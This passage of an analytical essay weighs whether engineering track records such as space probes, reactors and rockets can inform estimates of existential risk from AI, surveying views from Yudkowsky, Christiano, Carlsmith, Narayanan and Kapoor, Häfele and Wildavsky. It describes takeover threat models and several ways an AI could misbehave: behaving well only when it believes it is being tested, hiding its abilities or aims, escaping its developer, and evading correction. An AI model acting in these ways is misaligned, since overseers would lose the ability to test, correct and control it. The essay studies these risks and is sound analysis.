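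They also mention two features that could make AI easier than a nuclear power plant. AI systems might help with alignment, as people in the industry often suggest. A designer who fully understood an AI system could also choose a great deal about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They expect little help from AI systems because people have no good way to check the solutions those systems propose, and they say nobody is close to understanding an AI system that well. They conclude that analogies with earlier technologies "only apply in narrow ways".

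Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who gave the earlier space capsule example, adds that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a rocket, might try to work out whether people are testing it, and could behave well only when it thought they were. Engineers can test a capsule with a dummy in place of an astronaut because the capsule will work the same way with either.

These differences strengthen the argument only if the older cases set a minimum, like the Swedish official's budget for decommissioning reactors, so that trouble with a simpler technology implies at least as much trouble with a harder one. That requires both technologies to fail for similar reasons. If an AI system fails because it has goals of its own, the history of leaking valves is little help in estimating how often that will happen. Each additional difference may make AI look more dangerous while making the older cases less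 useful for estimating how likely it is to fail.

### The projects engineers turn down

Yudkowsky thinks competent engineers succeed largely because they refuse projects they do not know how to do. He imagines asking a nuclear engineer for a reactor that uses only plain water to absorb neutrons. The engineer would call the idea dumb and say no. Water also slows neutrons down, and heat from the reactor can turn it to steam. Operators cannot add or remove much of it as fast as they can insert a boron rod, and changing its flow also changes how much heat it carries away.

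He then imagines asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse this too, because scientists don't have a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. A space probe begins with a design that should work, for well-understood reasons, if nothing surprising happens. Reviews and tests protect that design from surprises, and without such a design there is nothing for them to protect. Yudkowsky says superintelligence is in the same position as the virus, and that scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside large language models.

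If he is right, the success rate of past space probes is too favourable a guide to superintelligence, because it leaves out the projects that engineers declined to start. But his evidence is two invented conversations, with no record of real refusals. In a footnote, he describes metallurgists before the twentieth century who worked from recipes without understanding the crystal structure of their alloys. People can succeed without a good theory when they can throw away a bad batch and start again, but the lack of a theory is much more worrying when failure is irrecoverable.

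The essay also suggests that a team would have less than a 10% chance of landing a probe if it believed that radio updates had solved the problem of the probe being out of reach. In a comment, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, gives a capable but naive team a 6–12% chance of getting its rocket's upper stage to work on the first attempt and a 2–4% chance of doing the same with the lander, or about 0.3% for both. These are informal guesses, and he took one of the figures behind them from ChatGPT. In another comment he is much more hopeful about AI, partly because weaker systems might help with alignment research, and he deliberately does not explain the contrast.

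### Which engineering methods could apply to AI

If the comparison holds, AI developers could try to copy the methods that make probes work. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said in 2021 that people worried about extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply. He does not claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, but he spent about six years at a firm where colleagues built submarine missile guidance systems and a component of the Parker Solar Probe.

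He describes their method roughly as follows:

- The engineers know exactly what the device should do and what conditions it must withstand.
- They have a model that predicts the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts, including the effects of faulty parts.
- They run simulations and physical tests that produce many measurements, and compare these with the model to discover what it has left out.
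- They inspect the device at each stage of assembly, and their organisation investigates faults and near misses.

Under the third practice, a device that passes a vibration test can still worry its engineers if the measurements don't match their predictions, because the mismatch means they have misunderstood something.

Byrnes does not think developers can currently apply this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Engineers can specify how often a sensor must report a measurement and how large an error they will accept. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a comparable specification for running Amazon in 1994, because he and his employees had not yet invented much of what the company would do. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could find plans its owners had not thought of.

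One response is to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in a list of prohibitions. If developers could make the system obey the spirit of its rules, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Byrnes still thinks the engineers' practices are the minimum needed to make the task "very difficult" instead of hopeless. An AGI will eventually have its first opportunity to take power irreversibly, just as the solar component had a first encounter with the Sun's outer atmosphere. He suspects a useful specification would describe the system's motives more than its actions, but he says he does not know how to write one or test a system against it.

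Gradual progress does not reassure him unless someone can explain how the earlier steps make the later ones safer. He gives the example of someone who worries that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and so first tests one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth. The small explosions may be safe, but that does not show that the large one will be. His own account of engineering suggests that such tests would be useful if a theory related their measurements to the larger explosion.

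A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using these methods more modestly, to make AI systems extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking, even if the larger problem remains unsolved. Byrnes considers that better than nothing, but distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness when conditions change. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm indoor track may fail at once in cold rain. Another commenter proposes using many AI systems to check one another, as organisations do with fallible people. If 99.9% of them behaved well, the rest might do little damage. But this would require the systems to fail independently, and copies of the same model could share a fault.

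## The case for learning step by step from earlier systems

A space probe launches once, but AI developers build a long series of systems and can look for faults in each before building a stronger one. People more hopeful than Yudkowsky often start from this difference. Some accept that a critical try is coming but argue that work on weaker systems can prepare developers for it. Others doubt that there will be a single decisive moment, because new technologies change the world through years of gradual use.

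### Preparing for a critical try

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and he agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expects them to learn a lot beforehand. When he wrote, researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and unmet standards for understanding the inside of AI systems. He expects work on these problems to give plenty of feedback about which methods succeed.

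Yudkowsky argues that a safety method developed on weak systems has to survive a drastic change in intelligence. Christiano doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI requires this, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He compares them to animal breeders, and thinks that if someone had been breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite likely have both traits across today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it might not break down until humans were far beyond their present abilities. This thought experiment assumes that the breeders can tell real friendliness from a good imitation.

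Christiano also doubts that AI systems will hide their abilities until they are strong enough to take over. Training keeps adjusting systems towards whatever scores well, so it should weed out those that hold back on impressive tasks. By the time a system can do something very dangerous, people should have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. This argument works better for hidden abilities than for hidden aims. Christiano says that, at some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training to preserve their influence.

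Weaker systems may also help with alignment research. Christiano expects them to generate research ideas, find problems and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could check such contributions, but Christiano replies that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. He accepts that faster research doesn't eliminate the problem. The same systems would also speed up work on making AI more capable, which leaves less time for alignment.

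Christiano worries that nothing will force companies to use what researchers learn. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not push it to solve alignment in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. He therefore argues only that useful lessons will be available, not that developers will act on them.

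In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith says a try becomes critical as soon as AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, which he calls having a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, the systems' weakness protects people somewhat. Afterwards, people depend on the systems' motives, and people may not know that they have passed this point. Carlsmith describes four ways of reaching it, some easier to prevent than others.

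| How AI systems could take over | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system acts alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system |
| Several systems coordinate | Denying them the means to coordinate, and relying less on AI systems to guard against one another |
| Many systems seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder to prevent than coordination, since cutting off communication would not be enough |
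| Many systems seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Noticing and correcting each case before others add to it |

The time between incidents affects how much people can learn. Suppose one AI system escapes from its developer and begins to acquire resources, and another later does the same in a different country. People may have regained control and learned from the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may not have if it comes within a few days. A war or natural disaster could remove that gap by giving many systems a reason to act at once.

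Carlsmith's four cases also involve a trade-off. The obvious way to restrain a powerful AI system is to have other powerful systems guard it. This makes it harder for one system to take over, but the guards might be able to take over together. Carlsmith thinks the danger depends mainly on how hard it will be to give these systems safe motives, but he doesn't try to estimate that difficulty.

In a 2026 comment under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Marks restated a view he had first published in 2022. His argument runs roughly as follows:

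1. At each level of AI capability, there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe.
2. Developers can change that probability substantially by preparing with less capable systems.
3. How much they gain depends on how long they have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.
4. The situation recurs a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can deal with the danger from then on.

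Marks counts more than experiments as preparation. He includes control research, which aims to limit the harm an AI system could do even if its goals are bad, as well as protecting the wider world against attack and getting weaker systems to do useful work. Some of this would help even if none of researchers' findings about the motives of weak systems held for stronger ones. For example, a well-defended computer network is harder to break into whatever the intruder wants. But Marks doesn't say how far he expects the probability to fall.

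### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky complains that people misrepresent him as wanting humanity to learn nothing from earlier systems and do everything from theory. One commenter checked *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems but was extremely negative about how much it would help with dangerous ones. The commenter rated Christiano's description "25% strawman" but thought Marks's milder complaint, that the essay downplays trial and error, was accurate.

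Much of this disagreement is about wording. The claim that developers can't learn about alignment from weak systems can mean that they would learn nothing or that they would learn too little, and Yudkowsky means the second. As another commenter points out, a person can consistently think that experiments are incredibly valuable and that developers won't learn enough from them.

The decisive situation will differ from earlier tests, and the remaining disagreement is about how many of those differences matter. One commenter suggests that someone with Yudkowsky's view expects a single relevant difference to be enough to cause disaster. A more optimistic person expects fewer relevant differences, or thinks developers could survive more of them.

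The answer depends heavily on how likely each difference is to defeat the safety methods. If there are five independent differences, the chance that at least one defeats them is about 41% when each has a 10% chance of doing so, and about 5% when each has a 1% chance. Nobody in the exchange offers measurements showing which figure is closer. Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and Marks says Yudkowsky's essay didn't change his mind because it doesn't address how much preparation would help.

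Another commenter thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that one future step will be crucially different from all earlier ones, because research on forecasting suggests that people can usually learn something from similar cases. This is a fair reason to reject the claim that weak systems teach nothing, but Yudkowsky doesn't make that claim.

### When there is more than one critical try

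Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the danger to recur as developers build stronger systems. In Kokotajlo's example of two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, the total risk is 5/9, or about 56%. With a third try it rises to 19/27, or about 70%. These totals assume that surviving one try doesn't improve the odds of the next. The table compares that assumption with three others, keeping the first try's chance of failure at one-third in every row.

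| Assumption | Total risk after 2 tries | After 5 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, one-third risk each | 56% | 87% | 98% |
| Risk halves after each success (1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) | 44% | 52% | 53% |
| Risk falls slowly (1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on) | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| One shared flaw would ruin every try, and nothing else can go wrong | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the risk halves after each success, the total never goes much above 53%, however many tries there are. If the risk falls slowly, the total keeps climbing towards 100%, even though developers do better every time. Continued learning is therefore enough only if the risk falls quickly or the series ends early. Kokotajlo expects the series to end, because AI systems should eventually find a method of alignment that works for all their successors.

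In the halving case, most of the risk comes from the first critical try. Developers have no earlier critical success to learn from, so they can reduce that risk only by preparing, for example with weaker systems. If they cut it to one in six, and later risks halved as before, the total risk would level off at about 30% instead of 53%.

The risk could also rise from one try to the next. Kokotajlo expects that, for a time, AI systems will find it easier to make their successors smarter than to align them, and he thinks competition will leave companies little time for safety. He reports that in several wargames at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the AI systems warned chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The executives went ahead anyway because they feared their rivals would. These role-playing exercises had unpublished rules and are weak evidence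 about real companies, but they illustrate how people could be warned and still not lower the next risk. If the risk rose from one third on the first try to one half on the second, the total risk over both tries would be 67%.

Positive correlation between tries lowers the total risk. Suppose there is a one-third chance that the developers' method has a flaw that would ruin every try, as in the last row of the table. Surviving the first try then shows that the flaw is absent, so further tries add no risk. Partial correlation gives a total between 33% and 56% for two tries. For instance, if there is a two-in-nine chance that both would fail, the total is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/9 = 4/9, the same as when success on the first try halves the risk of the second.

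This reassurance depends on the flaw becoming visible on the first try. A flaw that did no harm until systems became much stronger would remain through the early successes, which would make developers too confident.

Although correlation between critical tries helps developers, who have to succeed at every one, correlation between safeguards within a single try makes failure more likely, because one working safeguard may be enough. Two independent safeguards that each fail a third of the time will both fail one time in nine, but two that share the same flaw will both fail one time in three.

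### Doubting that there is a decisive moment

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They expect those effects to arrive gradually, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes much.

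*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each stage. Invention produces a new capability, such as a large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. His example of adaptation, the last stage, is extreme personalisation. Adaptation may also require organisations and laws to change, which can take decades. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

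In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Companies, governments and individuals therefore have many opportunities to intervene, even if capabilities advance rapidly. They think this would remain true if AI systems began to improve their own design, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. They also think AI's social effects are hard to predict, noting that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about how it would affect society. They would rather build resilience, so that institutions can respond to harms nobody foresaw.

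Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption to explain why economic change will take time, but they defend their view of safety separately. They argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Both arguments start from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Someone who rejects that premise could still accept that offices will be slow to adopt AI, but would have much less reason to feel safe.

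Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the distinction in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they had renamed after the essay. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of risk. They wrote that the danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They kept their thesis and still preferred resilience to strict limits on who can have advanced AI, partly because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons.

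Narayanan and Kapoor's point about attackers also applies to an AI system with harmful aims of its own. If the system could do serious damage from inside its developer's network, it wouldn't matter that hospitals and law firms had not yet adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on their claim that people could keep the system under control, which is the claim Yudkowsky would reject. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, makes the related objection that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

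Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to say what will follow the advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers. A critical try could therefore still come after the period they discuss. They also acknowledge that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong.

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment draws on both lines of thought. The company releases increasingly capable models one after another to learn from how people use and misuse them and to give society time to adapt. Public use can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss, because many more people try many more things, but the public can only test models that the company has decided to release.

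Kokotajlo thinks a critical try could come before release, for example when a new AI system is running its developer's research and could take over the company. The company would then have to rely on what it had learned from earlier models. In Marks's terms, releasing the earlier models would count as preparation, and how much that helped would depend on how closely they resembled the new one.

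## The case that no past project is comparable

Almost no earlier engineering project could have ended humanity, however badly it went. Humanity survived the building of bridges, tram lines and space probes, but that is weak evidence about the safety of a project that might kill everyone.

To calculate a base rate, an analyst needs past cases in which the outcome could have happened. Very few past projects could have caused human extinction. Nuclear weapons may be one case, and physicists have checked a handful of experiments beforehand for dangers to the whole planet, but these are far too few to give a rate.

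The objection is only that no other firm's records could include the catastrophic outcome in question. AI development may still resemble other projects in other respects. AI companies have budgets, deadlines and test procedures that an analyst could compare with those of other firms. The IT managers whom Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied were often wrong to call their projects unique, because somebody had done similar work before.

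On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI differs from every precedent, and they treat the lack of an "established playbook" as a reason for alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor also think extinction from AI would be unlike any past event, but they conclude that this risk does not justify government restrictions on AI development. The premise is compatible with both conclusions because it rules out precedent as evidence about the risk without providing any other evidence.

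### One case belongs to many classes

Even someone who thought past cases were worth counting would have to decide which ones to count. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of living in Madeira. Suppose that nine out of ten English people are worse off for living there, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis are better off. The man belongs to both groups, so whether he should expect to benefit depends on which group is used.

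Records of English people with tuberculosis would help if they existed, but the man also belongs to other classes based on his age, occupation and family history. Narrowing the class makes it fit him better but leaves fewer people in it, until he is the only one left and there is no rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rivals to the frequency account of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem. He thinks the accounts that escape it leave unclear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction purely as a degree of belief still needs a reason for choosing 10% over 1%, and will usually have to refer to similar cases or to a theory.

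Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they make many predictions and can check them against outcomes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for an insurer.

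Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of Greece leaving the eurozone, which no country had done by 2015. A forecaster could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock thinks reference classes are useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI much closer to unique than either of these events.

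In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* which class AI belongs to. Hanson compared AI with the few earlier changes that greatly accelerated economic growth, such as farming and industry. He expected another acceleration, with the gains spread over much of the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the evolution of human intelligence, which made humans far more capable than other animals, and thought an AI system that could improve its own design might similarly surpass everyone else. He also objected to forecasting from resemblances when the underlying causes might differ.

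Hanson's class has only a few members and Yudkowsky's comparison has essentially one, so neither could provide much of a base rate. They mainly disagreed about which similarities matter. To answer that, they needed a theory of how AI progress works, so they needed an inside view before they could take an outside one. Someone who declares AI incomparable also needs such a theory to decide which differences matter.

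### Probabilities as a guide to policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or asking people to trust a personal judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Their example of an extinction risk that people can estimate is an asteroid impact. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but people have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The method works because asteroids are a purely physical system.

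Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain uses. This assumption is much less certain than the assumptions about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could keep control of the system.

If no past project is comparable, estimates of the risk have to rest on personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

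| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The figures at opposite corners of the table differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation and no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster.

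A good track record doesn't settle which of these forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who had called many elections correctly would not convince us that aliens were about to land. They also consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the events are spread evenly across all probabilities, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

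That conclusion is too strong, because the huge totals come from averaging the small risks together with everything else. Someone could check the low forecasts separately. If a forecaster accurately gave each of 500 independent events a 1% chance, the chance that none would happen is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This check can therefore reveal fairly quickly whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk of floods or equipment failures. But we would still need a reason to think that skill at forecasting such events extends to superintelligence.

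Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and some people in AI safety seem to announce a high estimate to show their commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimating the risk too, but they find these less persuasive and do not discuss them.

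Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about what governments might do with estimates of AI risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could seem to justify almost any precaution, including a ban on AI development. They think a government needs a better basis than guesswork for such a restrictive step, because a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible.

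A reader commented under the essay that if the risk is so hard to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also thought that policies should work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but that is a principle about government and doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts. Someone who put the burden on the companies creating the risk could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about forecasting and still support restrictions.

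Another reader questioned what the probability is supposed to measure. For an asteroid, we can ask what would happen if nobody intervened, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Two forecasters might therefore agree about the technology but give different probabilities because they expect different amounts of effort on safety.

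### Foresight in place of trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't deal with existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He concluded that people have to foresee new dangers and pay for prevention before anyone has seen the harm.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Despite the lack of precedent, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, which he presents as his own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on this estimate, but Ord and Bostrom could reply that a government that waits for a reliable frequency will act too late.

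This position's weak point is that foresight is often wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom himself as writing that risk estimates are prone to error, and that for unlikely but disastrous events the possibility of error often matters more than anything else in the calculation. Bostrom wants forecasters to allow for that possibility. But if we cannot learn from the disaster, we may also be unable to find out that we were guarding against the wrong one.

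### Häfele on reactors

Engineers faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had worked on reactor design, supported nuclear energy and thought its opponents were wrong about much. But in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), he argued that these opponents had noticed a real change in the kind of problem engineers were trying to solve.

Engineers understand the laws of nature that govern a control rod, but to predict how a particular rod will behave they also need to know its exact condition and surroundings, which they can never measure completely. With backup systems, they can make the remaining risk as small as they like, but never zero. Engineers had traditionally dealt with that risk by trial and error, which Häfele thought was unacceptable for reactors because the consequences would be too great. He wrote that any country would be too small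 for the experiment, and that "eventually even the globe itself is too small".

Reactor engineers tested the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately, but then had to make assumptions about how these parts would interact. A test of the whole plant requires fewer assumptions, but Häfele pointed out that engineers also learn less from it. At the extreme, they learn only that one device worked at one time and place. The same problem affects anyone who wants to use a single successful demonstration to reassure people about superintelligence.

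He used the word "hypotheticality" for the condition in which experience can no longer settle an argument about risk. One of his examples was a dispute about radiation from the routine operation of power plants. Two critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued as follows, in Häfele's simplified version:

1. Experiments at doses of 50 rem or more suggest about 120 extra cancers per million people for each rem.
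2. The regulatory limit was 0.17 rem a year, and the United States had about 200 million people.
3. If everyone received that dose, there would be 120 × 200 × 0.17, or roughly 4,000, extra cancers a year.

In practice, plants kept exposure below 0.005 rem a year, and regulators later adopted that as the limit. At that dose, the same calculation gives 120 extra cancers. But it assumes that harm falls in exact proportion to the dose, even at a dose ten thousand times smaller than those in the experiments. Häfele saw no way to test this, because researchers could not hold everything else in people's lives constant.

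His answer was to compare new risks with familiar ones, which he called "embedding". Natural radiation averaged about 0.12 rem a year, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains could add 0.05 rem a year, ten times the new limit for power plants. He also compared nuclear power with its alternatives, which would not necessarily avoid hypotheticality. By his estimate, solar power on the scale the world might eventually need would cover about twenty times the area of West Germany, and it might disturb the climate in ways nobody could test beforehand either.

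For what remained, Häfele recommended formal debate. He thought licensing hearings had improved reactor designs by forcing engineers to answer objections to a specific plant by a deadline. Debate seems useful for AI too because it can expose careless reasoning, but it cannot replace a test. Embedding, which means judging a new risk against one people already live with, helps less. People can ask whether a little more radiation matters because they have always lived with some, but they have no such experience with even a weak superintelligence.

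Häfele wrote that trial and error was both unacceptable and impossible for reactors. Later accidents showed that it was possible, since engineers learned from them, though Chernobyl did terrible harm. It would be impossible with an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. His argument was partly a value judgement about reactors, so it is stronger when applied to extinction, provided the technology could in fact cause it.

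### Wildavsky's defence of error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that this kind of caution would make people less safe. Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), attacking the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. The steam engine would never have met that demand. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. First models are rarely reliable, and people find their faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

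He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, from resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm. He thought societies need both, but that too much anticipation weakens resilience. People can imagine endless harms, and guarding against all of them uses up money and skill they will need to recover from the ones they failed to imagine. In energy, he wanted to guard only against the most likely or most dangerous problems and to rely on a variety of sources for the rest. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

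*Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988) developed this into a general theory, while accepting that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people could predict the danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he favoured resilience, because precautions based on poor knowledge may do more harm than good.

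The theory depends on what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, the idea that a whole stays safe because its parts take risks. For example, an economy adapts when firms go bankrupt. But this works only if the whole survives the failure of a part. A superintelligence that could kill everyone would break the rule, since one company's mistake could destroy the society that would otherwise learn from it.

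Wildavsky had already recognised this kind of exception. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that in a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Bostrom and Wildavsky therefore agree more than their slogans suggest, though they would probably have disagreed about how often a new technology creates such a situation and how far to trust people who say that one has.

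Neither strategy suits superintelligence well, as its critics describe it. Resilience doesn't help if nobody can recover from the failure. Anticipation requires good predictions and a known remedy, and the critics say developers have neither. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Wildavsky would have pointed out that giving up a technology also does harm, because people continue to suffer from whatever it could have cured. That harm is serious, but people who live with a disease for longer can still look for another cure.

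Wildavsky's most useful advice here may be to "sample the unknown in small doses", which Short quotes approvingly. Work on weaker AI systems could be one such dose, if what developers learn from it still holds for stronger systems.

Short is less convinced by Wildavsky's wider claim that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers because society has become safer while adopting them. He replies that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered, and that governments improved public health partly by looking for problems in advance. He also objects that counting total benefits ignores who gets hurt, because the people who suffer from an error may not be the ones who chose to risk it.

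### Splitting the risk into three parts

Extinction from AI has no precedent, but some of the steps that might lead to it do. Suppose that three things have to happen in turn:

1. The AI system has a serious fault.
2. Nobody corrects the fault in time.
3. The uncorrected fault kills everyone.

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the three probabilities, as long as each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If, for illustration, the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 times the third.

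| Chance that an uncorrected fault kills everyone | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 18% |

Past projects can help us estimate how likely a serious fault is, because engineers have recorded many in complex systems. They are only partly useful for estimating how likely people are to correct a fault in time. Records show how quickly operators noticed and repaired faults in reactors or software, but those faults didn't try to avoid correction, as a misaligned AI system might. Past projects provide almost no evidence about how likely an uncorrected fault is to cause a catastrophe, because that depends on what a superintelligence could do and how well people could defend themselves.

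Evidence from past projects can therefore narrow the estimate but not settle it. Suppose we initially knew only that the first number, the chance of a serious fault, was between 0.2 and 0.8. With the second number still at 0.5 and the third between 0.01 and 0.9, the overall probability would be between 0.1% and 36%. If past projects then convinced us that the first number was 0.4, the range would shrink to between 0.2% and 18%. That would be real progress, but the highest figure would still be 90 times the lowest.

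The division also shows where people disagree. Yudkowsky expects the third number to be high, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can keep the second one low, and Marks expects preparation with weaker systems to reduce the total.

All three numbers have to refer to the same kind of fault. The first number might be 0.9 and the third 0.02 if "serious fault" includes crashes and cheating on tasks, or the reverse if it means only that the system tries to seize power. With the second number at 0.5, the total is 0.9% either way. But engineering records are informative only about the broad kind of fault, and someone who took the first number from the broad definition and the third from the narrow one would get 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40%.

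## How often first attempts at complex projects have failed

New rockets fail on their first flight about half the time, while orbital launches as a whole fail about one time in twenty. A forecaster could cite either figure for a new project. Both come from records that include successes as well as failures, so they are better evidence of how often first attempts fail than the probes Yudkowsky selected.

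### Maiden flights of new rockets

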